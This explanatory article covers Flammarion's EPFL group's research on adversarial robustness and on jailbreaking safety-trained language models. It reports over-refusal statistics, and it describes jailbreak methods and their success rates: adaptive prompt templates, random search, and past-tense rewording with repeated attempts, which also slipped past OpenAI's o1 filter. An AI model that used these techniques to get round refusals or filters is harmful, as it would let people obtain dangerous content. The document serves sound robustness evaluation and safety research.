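# Nicolas Flammarion's group on the brittleness of refusal training and adaptive robustness evaluation

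## What did the group learn from attacks on image classifiers?

Nicolas Flammarion is a computer scientist at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, where he heads the Theory of Machine Learning Laboratory. In 2024 his group published experiments on how reliably large language models refuse harmful requests. The group argued that a model's robustness can be judged only with attacks fitted to that model, and that models often fail to refuse harmful requests worded differently from their training examples. The argument about fitted attacks predates chatbots and comes from research on image classifiers, which two of Flammarion's co-authors had worked on during their doctorates.

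Flammarion came to the subject from optimisation and learning theory. He completed his doctorate at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris in 2017, under Alexandre d'Aspremont and Francis Bach, and then worked with Michael I. Jordan at Berkeley. The prizes listed in EPFL's *Nicolas Flammarion* reflect this shift: a 2018 prize for the best thesis in optimisation, an outstanding paper award at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, and a Google award for trust and safety research in 2024.

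Maksym Andriushchenko was the lead author of both 2024 papers on language models, *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) and one on unfamiliar wording. He finished his doctorate under Flammarion that year and, according to Foresight Institute's *Maksym Andriushchenko*, now leads an AI safety group in Tübingen. Francesco Croce took his doctorate in Tübingen, joined Flammarion's laboratory as a postdoc and, according to his website, is now an assistant professor at Aalto University in Finland. Andriushchenko's later projects, such as his chapter of the International AI Safety Report 2026, are separate from Flammarion's work, but Croce and Flammarion still publish together.

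Flammarion commented on the language-model results in a December 2024 EPFL news article, *Can we convince AI to answer harmful requests?* He defined adaptive attacks as attacks "specifically designed to target a given defense" and said the findings showed "a critical gap in current approaches to LLM safety". He wanted models to be robust enough for people to use them confidently in daily life. Andriushchenko said in the same article that applying existing attacks directly generally leads to "a significant overestimation of robustness".

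### Refusal training and jailbreaks

A language model that has only learned to predict text will continue a harmful request about as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore add refusal training, usually in two stages. They first fine-tune the model to imitate example conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests. Then people compare alternative answers, and further training makes the kind they preferred more likely. Both stages make harmful answers less likely, but neither is designed to erase what the model has already learned. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a harmful answer likely again.

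To find out how well a model's refusals hold, developers have to attack them. When an attack fails, the model may be robust or the attack may have been poor. Researchers working on image classifiers faced this ambiguity years earlier, in a setting simple enough to define exactly.

### Robustness as a worst case

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. Take a classifier *f*, an image *x* and its correct label *y*. Let *L* be the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for the change δ that does the most damage within a fixed limit:

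maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Researchers usually measure δ by the largest change to any single colour value, called the ℓ∞ norm. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value by up to eight steps, which people seldom notice. Text has no equally natural ε. The limit ε is part of the threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can access and may change. In a white-box threat model the attacker knows the whole network, while in a black-box one the attacker can only submit images and read the output.

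Robust accuracy is a worst-case measure, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. Computing it exactly is infeasible for networks of realistic size, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*, which Flammarion co-wrote. Researchers instead run attacks and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. If 60 out of 100 remain, the true figure is at most 60%, because a better attack might make the classifier mislabel some of those. A weak attack therefore makes a defence look better than it is.

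### How strong defences fell

Most white-box attacks follow the gradient. They compute how the loss responds to a tiny change in each pixel, change the image slightly to raise the loss, bring the total change back within the allowed limit, and repeat. A defence that makes the gradient useless to the attacker will stop such an attack even if all the adversarial examples still exist.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences with claimed white-box robustness, all accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven depended on hidden gradients. Some contained operations with no usable derivative, others added randomness, and a few passed the image through such a long computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues worked out substitutes for the missing gradients and broke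 six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within each defence's original threat model.

One of the defences, thermometer encoding, replaced each colour value with a string of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacks generated against it, it had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The new attack reduced that to 30%. Adversarial training alone gave about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust. The original results already gave reason to doubt the 80% figure, because adversarial images made for a different model had cut accuracy to 67%, and an attacker with full knowledge of a network should do at least as well as one who has never seen it.

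Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for plain adversarial training, even though it only approximates the problem it is meant to solve. They measured 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of roughly 8/255. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) had set out the problem as choosing the network's weights to minimise the average loss, where the loss on each image is the largest that a permitted change can cause. In practice, training uses a gradient attack to approximate that largest loss.

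The same paper contains an early definition of an adaptive attack as an attack built after the defence is final, with knowledge of how the defence works, and limited only by the threat model. A fixed attack is one that researchers take unchanged from earlier work. The authors also pointed out that one successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

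Researchers took the advice, at least formally, and the share of defence papers that reported an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, most of which had passed their own authors' adaptive tests, and circumvented all thirteen. A common fault in the original tests was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken another defence without adapting it to the new one, which in effect made it a fixed attack.

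Their first example shows how inaccurate such a test can be. A defence called k-winners-take-all keeps only the largest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image then make the loss jump, so the gradient at any one point gives almost no information about the loss nearby. The defence's developers reported 50.0% accuracy for an adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over many random points near the image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

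Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they studied, but this doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field because they picked defences that illustrated different ideas. They did choose them before knowing the results, and they reported every case. They also allowed that some of the techniques might help in another form. The stronger lesson is that no single attack would have been enough for all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

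### Square Attack and RobustBench

Flammarion's group built an attack that does not use gradients, so hiding them does not affect it. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), a collaboration between EPFL and Tübingen, assumes an attacker who sees only the scores that a classifier gives to each class. The attack uses random search, an idea from the 1960s. It repeatedly alters a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps each alteration that lowers the correct class's score relative to the others.

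On a standard ImageNet classifier, Square Attack succeeded on every image within its budget of 10,000 queries. It needed 73 queries on average, while the closest competitor by that measure needed 129. The more important test used a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist ℓ∞ changes. The Square Attack team measured changes by their Euclidean length instead, and the network's gradients were known to be misleading in that setting. At one limit on the size of the changes, the network's robust accuracy appeared to be 36.0% under a gradient attack with 100 random restarts, but a single run of Square Attack lowered it to 2.4%.

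Random search is sometimes weaker than gradient attacks. Against the same classifier, under the kind of change it had trained on, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.25%, while the best gradient attack reduced it to 88.13%. Random search is still useful because it fails for different reasons than gradient attacks do. When the group turned to language models in 2024, it cited the success of random search on vision models as one reason for using the method again.

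RobustBench is a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. A ranking needs the same test for every entry, but Tramèr and colleagues had just argued that no single test is enough. Croce and colleagues therefore restricted which classifiers could enter. They excluded those that have zero gradients, use randomness, or run an optimisation procedure each time they label an image. They tested the rest with AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that includes Square Attack. They also invited other researchers to submit adaptive attacks, and they list the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

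Another network here also used the k-winners design. Its reported accuracy was 52.4%. AutoAttack, a fixed suite of attacks, reduced that to 18.5%, and a simple adaptation, running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, reduced it to 7.4%. AutoAttack had therefore exposed most of the exaggeration, but its estimate was still more than twice the final one. In response, Croce and colleagues added an automatic warning for cases where Square Attack finds noticeably more failures than the gradient attacks do.

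Adaptive tests still change the leaderboard ranking. In April 2026, the second-placed model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard had a score of 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. An attack adapted to one of its components lowered the score to 73.10%, just behind the leader's 73.71%. This two-point drop is small compared with the collapses of 2018 and 2020. For classifiers that satisfy the entry rules, a good fixed suite of attacks now comes close to the best known estimate of robustness, but it took years of adaptive attacks to find out which rules and which suite would work.

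### What robustness costs

Adversarial training has made image classifiers more robust. Robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard rose from 44% to 71% in about six years, according to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, and the best results often came from very large models and industrial-scale computing. That is still far below the best accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, which *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts at about 100%.

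Defended models are also less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench with undefended counterparts. Compared with undefended networks of the same or similar architecture, the defended models' ordinary accuracy was on average 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points lower on the larger ImageNet collection at 4/255. These architecture-matched comparisons cover 184 of the 186 models. About half of them use a related architecture because no figure existed for the exact one, but the ImageNet comparisons all use the exact architecture.

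*On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026), which Flammarion co-wrote with Croce and two researchers at the Mila institute in Montreal, provides a worked example of the trade-off. The team studied tokenizers, which turn a picture into a sequence of codes from a fixed vocabulary so that a larger model can process it much as it processes text. They fine-tuned these tokenizers adversarially. An attack pushes the internal representation of an image as far as it can within the limit, and training pulls it back towards what the original tokenizer produced for the unaltered image. This needs no labels and leaves the rest of the system unchanged.

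For a tokenizer called UniTok, average accuracy across three image collections came out as follows.

| Version of UniTok | Unaltered images | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned at radius 4/255 | 82.4% | 60.3% | 36.0% |
| Fine-tuned at radius 8/255 | 77.8% | 65.1% | 50.1% |
| Fine-tuned at radius 12/255 | 72.8% | 61.8% | 51.5% |
| Fine-tuned at radius 16/255 | 66.7% | 58.7% | 49.3% |

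Out of 1,000 images, the original version labels 841 correctly without an attack and none under an attack that changes each colour value by at most two steps. The version fine-tuned at 8/255 labels 778 correctly without an attack, 63 fewer than the original, but 651 under the same attack. The attack still makes it mislabel 127 images that it otherwise gets right, and doubling the attack's limit reduces the number of correct labels to 501. Training against larger changes does not close this gap, since the version trained at 16/255 does worse than the one trained at 12/255 on every measure reported.

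The average also somewhat overstates performance on ImageNet, the hardest of the three collections. There, the 8/255 version's accuracy drops from 67.3% to 58.3% on unaltered images and is 40.3% under the weaker attack. All of these robust accuracies are upper bounds. Choosing the nearest code in a vocabulary has no useful gradient, so Bhagwatkar and colleagues had to supply an approximate one before AutoAttack could run, and someone may yet find a better approximation that strengthens the attack.

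Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. If every mistake counts the same, the averages imply that the 8/255 version gives more correct answers overall only once roughly 9% of incoming images are under the weaker attack. But some mistakes matter more than others. In captioning tests where they had access to the whole system, Bhagwatkar and colleagues altered images at 4/255 and made a multimodal language model with the original tokenizer produce captions of their choosing, including a request to transfer money. With the fine-tuned tokenizer, the model kept describing the picture.

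## How robust were safety-trained language models when attacks were fitted to them?

In April 2024 Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether the lesson from image classifiers also held for language models, in a paper later published at ICLR 2025. They attacked the leading safety-trained models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, among others. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the success rates don't describe current models, but they are still the main evidence for the group's claim about fitted attacks.

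### The goal and the set-up

An attacker on an image classifier has to keep the change within ε, but a jailbreak can be any text at all. The group therefore defined success by the model's answer. For a harmful request *R*, the attacker has to

find a prompt *P* such that Judge(LLM(*P*), *R*) = yes

where LLM(*P*) is the model's answer to the prompt. The judge takes this answer and the original request, and decides whether the answer counts as harmful. Nobody needed such a judge for images, because a program could compare the classifier's output with the correct label. With text, a mistaken judge produces a mistaken success rate.

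The group used 50 requests that other researchers had picked from the AdvBench collection, avoiding near-duplicates. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. GPT-4 was instructed to give a 10 only to answers that fully broke the rules and dealt with the whole request. The group designed an attack for each model and applied it to all 50 requests. The attacks they could try depended on the access each provider allowed. Meta and Google had published their models' weights, OpenAI's interface showed some of the probabilities behind each word, and Anthropic's returned only text but offered controls that OpenAI's lacked.

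### Results

The group began by handwriting a single prompt template into which any request could be inserted, and tuned it on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table compares this template with the attacks fitted to each model and with the best previously reported result.

| Model | Best earlier attack | Prompt tuned on GPT-3.5 Turbo | Attack fitted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94% | 100% | 100% |
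| GPT-4 Turbo | 59% | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | none | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 92% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-2-Chat-70B | 38% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | none | 20% | 100% |
| R2D2 | 61% | 8% | 100% |

Attacks fitted to GPT-4o and Llama-2-Chat succeeded on all 50 requests, although both models would have appeared perfectly robust if tested with the GPT-3.5 prompt alone. For GPT-4o, rewriting the prompt raised the success rate from 0% to 72%, and an automated search raised it to 100%. GPT-4 Turbo was the only target on which the group did not reach 100%, succeeding on 48 of 50 requests.

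R2D2 is the closest parallel to the defended image classifiers. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained it adversarially against GCG, a well-known gradient-based attack. The training made it more robust to every attack they tried, and GCG succeeded on only 6% of requests. Two attacks in which a second language model rewrites the request succeeded on 48% and 61%. The group's GPT-3.5 prompt succeeded on only 8%. But R2D2 had learned to refuse prompts of a particular form, and a prompt of a different form succeeded on 90% of requests, or 100% when combined with a search.

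That second prompt worked because it suited R2D2. It scored 0% on Llama-2-Chat-7B, so it was not simply stronger than the first. Mazeika and colleagues had themselves suggested that adversarial training might need several diverse attacks to give general robustness. The earlier figures for R2D2, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat-70B come from their study, which used different requests and a different judge, so the gaps in those rows are approximate.

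Anthropic's models varied in the same way. Prompts developed on GPT-4 succeeded on every request to Claude 3 Sonnet and on none to Claude 3 Opus. An attack that used a control in Anthropic's interface had a 100% success rate on both.

### Why a fixed suite gives only a lower bound

Let *s*(*P*, *R*) be 1 if prompt *P* gets a harmful answer to request *R*, and 0 if it does not. A model is vulnerable on *R* if any permitted prompt works. Its worst-case success rate is therefore the average, over all requests, of

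max *s*(*P*, *R*) over every permitted prompt *P*

A fixed suite contains only a few of the possible prompts, so its success rate is a lower bound on the worst case, just as measured robust accuracy was an upper bound on the true robustness of image classifiers. Andriushchenko and colleagues warned that even suites as large as HarmBench's can underestimate the worst case, and none of their own methods worked well on every model.

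The inequality also assumes that *s* is correct. If the judge mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones, the measured rate can exceed the true one, and the lower bound no longer holds.

### JailbreakBench

RobustBench had made a common test workable by restricting which classifiers could enter. Flammarion, Andriushchenko and Croce tried a different solution for language models in *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024), with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, ETH Zurich and Sony AI. They standardised the requests, the judge and the implementation of defences, but left the attacks open because they expected the right attack to differ from one defence to the next.

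The benchmark has 100 harmful requests in ten categories, 55 of them new. Each is paired with a harmless request on the same topic, to expose defences that simply refuse everything on a subject. Llama-2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna, an open model with little safety training, refused 9%. Some of these requests are borderline, and providers might disagree about them, but Llama-2's resistance to earlier attacks evidently came with a lot of over-refusal.

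This caution did not protect Llama-2 from the group's attack, which succeeded on 90% of the harmful requests. GCG succeeded on 3%, and PAIR, one of the attacks that use a second language model, on none. Against GPT-4, the group's attack succeeded on 78%, PAIR on 34% and GCG on 4%. These rates are lower than those in the original paper, partly because the requests were different. Against Llama-2, the attack still succeeded on all 18 requests taken from AdvBench but on only 85% of the 55 new ones, so the original 100% depended partly on which 50 requests were used. Chao and colleagues attribute such differences mostly to the mix of topics.

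The benchmark's first tests of defences show why it had to stay open to new attacks. One defence, which replaces about one word in twenty with a synonym before the model reads the prompt, cut the success rate of the group's attack on Llama-2 from 90% to 0%. But Chao and colleagues had reused prompts written for the undefended model, and they warned that such a test gives only a lower bound on the attack's success rate. An attacker who knew about the synonyms might do much better.

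### Choosing a judge

To choose a judge, Chao and colleagues had three experts label 200 answers to jailbreak prompts, 50 of which came from the group's own attack. The experts agreed about 95% of the time. The team then added 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones and compared six automated judges with the experts' majority vote. The results for four of the judges follow.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless answers called harmful | Harmful answers missed |
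|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

String matching looks for stock refusal phrases and counts an answer as harmful if it finds none, even if the answer is rambling or irrelevant. In an extreme case from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), attacks in languages with little training data averaged 96.0% success under string matching, but 2.7% when a language model scored the same attacks with stricter instructions.

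The benchmark adopted Llama-3-70B as its judge because the model did about as well as GPT-4 and has public weights, which let other researchers repeat the scoring. People who submit an attack or a defence may not use this judge during development, because they might fit their method to its mistakes.

### How much of the result survives judge errors?

A rating of 10 does not guarantee a harmful answer. On Claude 2.1, GPT-4 gave top marks to answers that began as if complying but then listed steps with no content. Andriushchenko and colleagues' success rate on Claude 2.1 was 14% with one attempt, 64% with ten and 100% with a hundred. They reported the judging problem and flagged the 100% figure because of it. Repeated attempts make a judge's errors more serious. If a judge wrongly rates one harmless answer in ten as harmful, and its errors are independent, a model that never gives a harmful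 answer will still appear to fail on 65% of requests within ten attempts and on almost all within a hundred. The 100% figure is therefore evidence of the judge's weakness, but poor evidence that Claude 2.1 gave harmful answers.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft use the Claude 2.1 case in a broader criticism of how researchers compare success rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that for a single attempt

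expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. One model appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60%, only because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on their answers.

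Chouldechova and colleagues also question whether elaborate attacks work better than simply repeating a request. They sent unaltered requests to Llama-2-Chat-7B 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. Another team, using a different judge, had measured an 88% success rate for the group's attack on the same model. However, many of the requests were fairly innocuous, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out elsewhere in the paper, which weakens the comparison. The model had already answered 31% of them when asked once. In JailbreakBench, models always give their most likely answer, so repeating a request to Llama-2 would gain almost nothing, yet the group's attack still reached 90%.

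The 2026 studies of judges raise a more general doubt about reported attack success rates. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for answers that four open models gave under five kinds of attack. On a balanced sample, four widely used judges were right only slightly more often than chance. Their errors had inflated the success rates of some attacks. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which tries very many slightly altered copies of a request, went from the highest success rate to the lowest after correction for false alarms.

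The coin-flip result comes from difficult cases, though, because people labelled only the answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded the plain refusals that judges classify easily. The study also did not test GPT-4 as a judge or the group's attack.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tests evaluators in a setting closer to the group's. One of its two datasets contains 400 labelled answers, refusals included, produced by five attacks, one of which is the group's. The best evaluator agreed with people on 92.3% of these answers. This method, which Chu, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed in *JADES*, splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. The same team made the dataset, which may have helped, but the method also did best on the other dataset, with 95.2%. JailbreakBench's judging instructions, run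 on a different model from the one the benchmark uses, were among the weaker methods. On the second dataset, which leaves out refusals, people agreed with only 64.7% of the successes this setup reported.

Judges also miss harmful answers. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested three small general-purpose models as judges on 596 labelled answers, and they caught 6% to 65% of the harmful ones. When Gao put a polite refusal before otherwise unchanged harmful text, the models reversed 39% to 88% of their correct verdicts. Better systems can also undercount jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which covers newer models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, used a panel of three evaluators that agreed with people on 89.0% of answers. The panel wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers but missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks.

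Andriushchenko and colleagues had anticipated some of these doubts. They read all the answers and found many false positives only for Claude 2.1. They also scored ten of the other models with three more judges. Llama-3-70B agreed with GPT-4 on 100% success for all ten, string matching gave 90% to 98%, and the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 gave 86% to 98%. String matching often counts harmless answers as successes, so its figures add little. The agreement between GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B is better evidence, but judges can make the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

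The group also hoped that better models would make better judges, and some evidence supports this. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) found that rewording safety policies without changing their meaning altered up to 9.1% of smaller judges' verdicts, beyond the usual random variation. The verdicts of GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, changed no more than random variation would explain. The study tested judgments of AI agents' actions, not of jailbreaks.

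To correct for judge error, Gao and Schwinn and colleagues both recommend multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that people confirm. Multiplying the group's 90% success rate on Llama-2 by Mu's precision figure of 64.7% gives a rough estimate of 58%. This is probably too low, because only 73 of the 330 answers in Mu's sample were harmful, and precision falls when harmful answers are rare. But it could be too high if the group's attack produced unusually misleading answers, which Chouldechova and colleagues think possible for attacks that add meaningless text. Still, 58% is far above GCG's uncorrected 3% on the same requests. The gap between fixed and fitted attacks is much too large for ordinary judge error to explain, although the exact figure of 100% is uncertain.

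It is harder to establish whether the answers would have helped anyone cause harm. Andriushchenko and colleagues concede that even a perfect score may not mean the content is useful, but they argue that an attacker can ask follow-up questions, and they show one conversation in which further requests drew more detail from Claude 3 Sonnet. JailbreakBench's default limit of 150 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, leaves little room for detail in a first answer. Human labels do not necessarily settle the matter either, because the people who labelled answers for Schwinn and colleagues were judging whether the model had complied, and they could mark instructions as harmful even if the instructions would not have worked.

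## Does refusal training carry over to requests unlike its training examples?

The attacks of April 2024 took skill to build, and many worked well only on the model they were built for. Three months later, *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) showed that a much simpler change, rewording harmful requests as questions about the past, was often enough to get models to comply. The method was the same for every model and needed only the access an ordinary user has. Developers can't put every wording of every harmful request into the training data, so they rely on models to generalise from a few examples of each kind of harm. The experiment tested that generalisation on models that newer ones have since replaced.

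### The past-tense experiment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion took the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each one up to 20 times. An attack on a request counted as successful if at least one version got a harmful answer. GPT-4, Llama-3-70B and a string-matching rule judged the answers. The table gives the success rates under the two language-model judges and the results of a future-tense version of the experiment. The o1 models in the last two rows write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

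| Model | Direct request (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (Llama-3 judge) | Future tense (GPT-4 judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 41% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
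| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 50% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |

The judges' verdicts differ considerably. More than half of the successes on Claude 3.5 Sonnet disappear when Llama-3 is the judge. Under both judges, however, Llama-3 8B and Claude are the most resistant models, and the effect on GPT-4o is large. Some of Llama-3 8B's resistance probably comes from a system prompt with instructions to avoid harmful content, since the other models ran with their default prompts.

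A comparison with GCG, an older gradient-based attack, illustrates the group's argument about fixed attacks. According to the Llama-3 judge, GCG prompts built on another model succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of requests to GPT-4o, while the past-tense rewording succeeded on 47% and 65%. Anyone who had tested only with the GCG prompts would have concluded that OpenAI had largely solved the problem by the time it released GPT-4o.

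### What twenty attempts add

The rise from 1% to 88% on GPT-4o reflects both the change of wording and the use of up to 20 attempts per request. A single past-tense attempt succeeded 57% of the time, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 1% for direct requests.

If every attempt on every request had an independent 57% chance, the probability that a given request would survive all 20 would be

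0.43²⁰ ≈ 0.00000005

or about one in 20 million. In fact 12 of the 100 requests survived, so the chance of success must vary a lot between requests. If request *i* succeeds with probability *pᵢ* on each attempt, the expected success rate after *k* attempts is the average over all requests of

1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ

A request with only a 10% chance of succeeding per attempt would succeed at least once in 20 attempts 88% of the time. Most of the 12 requests that never succeeded therefore probably had a chance of a few per cent or less per attempt.

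Repeated attempts also compound a judge's mistakes, as they did with Claude 2.1. If the judge wrongly counted one in ten failed attempts as successes, that alone could produce an 88% success rate within 20 attempts. GPT-4, the judge, cannot have erred that often on every model, because the measured rate for Llama-3 8B was only 27%. But plain refusals are easy to judge, and errors may have been more common on models that gave long, evasive or partly relevant answers. This problem affects the single-attempt figure much less.

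For most models, the attack worked almost every time on requests involving hacking, fraud and economic harm, but less often on those involving harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the second group contains more conspicuous words, which are often enough to trigger a refusal. They also noticed that the attack was less effective on very specific tasks, such as writing a particular poem. Questions about how people did something in the past suit requests for knowledge better than requests for new writing, so some of these failures may reflect the limits of the rewording rather than the strength of the refusals.

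### Is it the past tense that matters?

The future-tense results show that tense matters. When the questions concerned the future, the attack success rate fell from 53% to 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only to 61% on GPT-4o, and it hardly changed on R2D2.

Something other than the past must therefore account for much of the effect on GPT-4o, possibly the question form. The rewording turned requests, many of them instructions, into questions, and the experiment had no condition that turned them into present-tense questions. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) examined 13 cases in which a model refused a statement but not the corresponding question, and still didn't refuse when the prompt went on to affirm the statement. Restoring an internal difference between the two versions brought the refusal back in 12 of the 13. Because the cases were selected for this mismatch, they show that question form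 can affect refusal but not how often it does.

As judged by GPT-4, o1-mini resisted past-tense requests no better than GPT-4o mini, and o1-preview did only slightly better, although OpenAI had trained the reasoning of both o1 models on its usage policies. However, the o1 models' answers were often less useful to an attacker. Some gave general advice on writing an article instead of the requested article, and some lacked detailed instructions. OpenAI had also put a filter in front of these models, which blocked 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones, so the rewording often got past the filter too, even though Andriushchenko and Flammarion had not tried to defeat it.

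### Can more training examples close the gap?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to find out whether the weakness was easy to repair. They randomly split the 100 requests into two halves, trained the model to answer 394 past-tense versions of one half with a one-sentence refusal, and tested it on the other half. They also included ordinary conversations in the training data so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. They varied the number of these conversations between about 900 and 19,000 and kept the 394 refusals fixed.

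| Refusals as a share of the fine-tuning data | Past-tense success (GPT-4 judge) | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough to stop the attack on requests the model had not trained on. But the training also increased over-refusal, which the team measured on JailbreakBench's 100 borderline harmless requests. The rise from 3% to 6% is three requests and could be chance, but the version that fully stopped the attack refused 22 of them. For comparison, Llama-3 8B refused 19% of the harmless requests, and the attack succeeded on 27% of the harmful ones. The 2% mixture did better on both counts, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion expected more data to improve the trade-off further.

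*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) suggests that some of the wrongful refusals of harmless requests occurred because all 394 training examples used the same refusal sentence. In its experiments, models trained on such boilerplate wrongly refused more harmless requests than models trained on the reasons for refusing without the refusal sentence. Using 15 different phrasings reduced these refusals, but not as much as leaving the sentence out.

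The ordinary conversations may also have been the wrong kind of training data. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to models learning to associate refusal with the harmless parts of harmful training examples. Adding harmless examples that contain those parts reduced over-refusal more than adding general conversation data did, and took far fewer examples. For the past-tense experiment, the matching examples would be harmless questions about the history of sensitive subjects.

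Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, offer a possible mechanism. They trained very small networks on two copying tasks, then fine-tuned them to refuse one of the two. Networks that had learned both tasks together used a shared pathway for them, and early in fine-tuning they wrongly refused the permitted task as well. When one task had dominated early training, the pathways were more separate and refusal spilled over much less. In both cases the refusals relied on the components that had previously done the task. The experiment cannot establish whether large models work in a similar way, but if they do, it would be hard to teach them to refuse harmful questions about the past without affecting other historical questions.

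Such repairs also tend to be narrow. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) trained a model against a list of known attacks, including the past-tense attack, and the final model resisted all of them. It still failed on 38% of requests under the group's own adaptive attack from April 2024, which was not on the list. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) had earlier found the same pattern in a setting with no uncertainty about judging, because an answer was unsafe if it contained the word "purple". Fine-tuned models avoided the word on every ordinary test question, but GCG could make them produce it, though with more difficulty.

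### Unfamiliar wording or legitimate history?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion think the gap arises mainly because past-tense requests are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the refusal examples in the training data. They classify their attack as mismatched generalization, a term from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). Pretraining uses far more varied text than safety training, so a model acquires abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. It can follow a request that uses one of those abilities without having learned to refuse it. *Jailbroken* contrasts this with competing objectives, where a prompt puts a model's training to be helpful in conflict with its training to be safe.

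Wei and colleagues' best example of mismatched generalization was encoded text. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 had learned to read it from the web but had probably never learned to refuse harmful requests written that way. Many of the underlying requests came from the developers' own safety tests, so only their form was unfamiliar. The team concluded that the problem might get worse as models grew larger unless safety training broadened along with their abilities.

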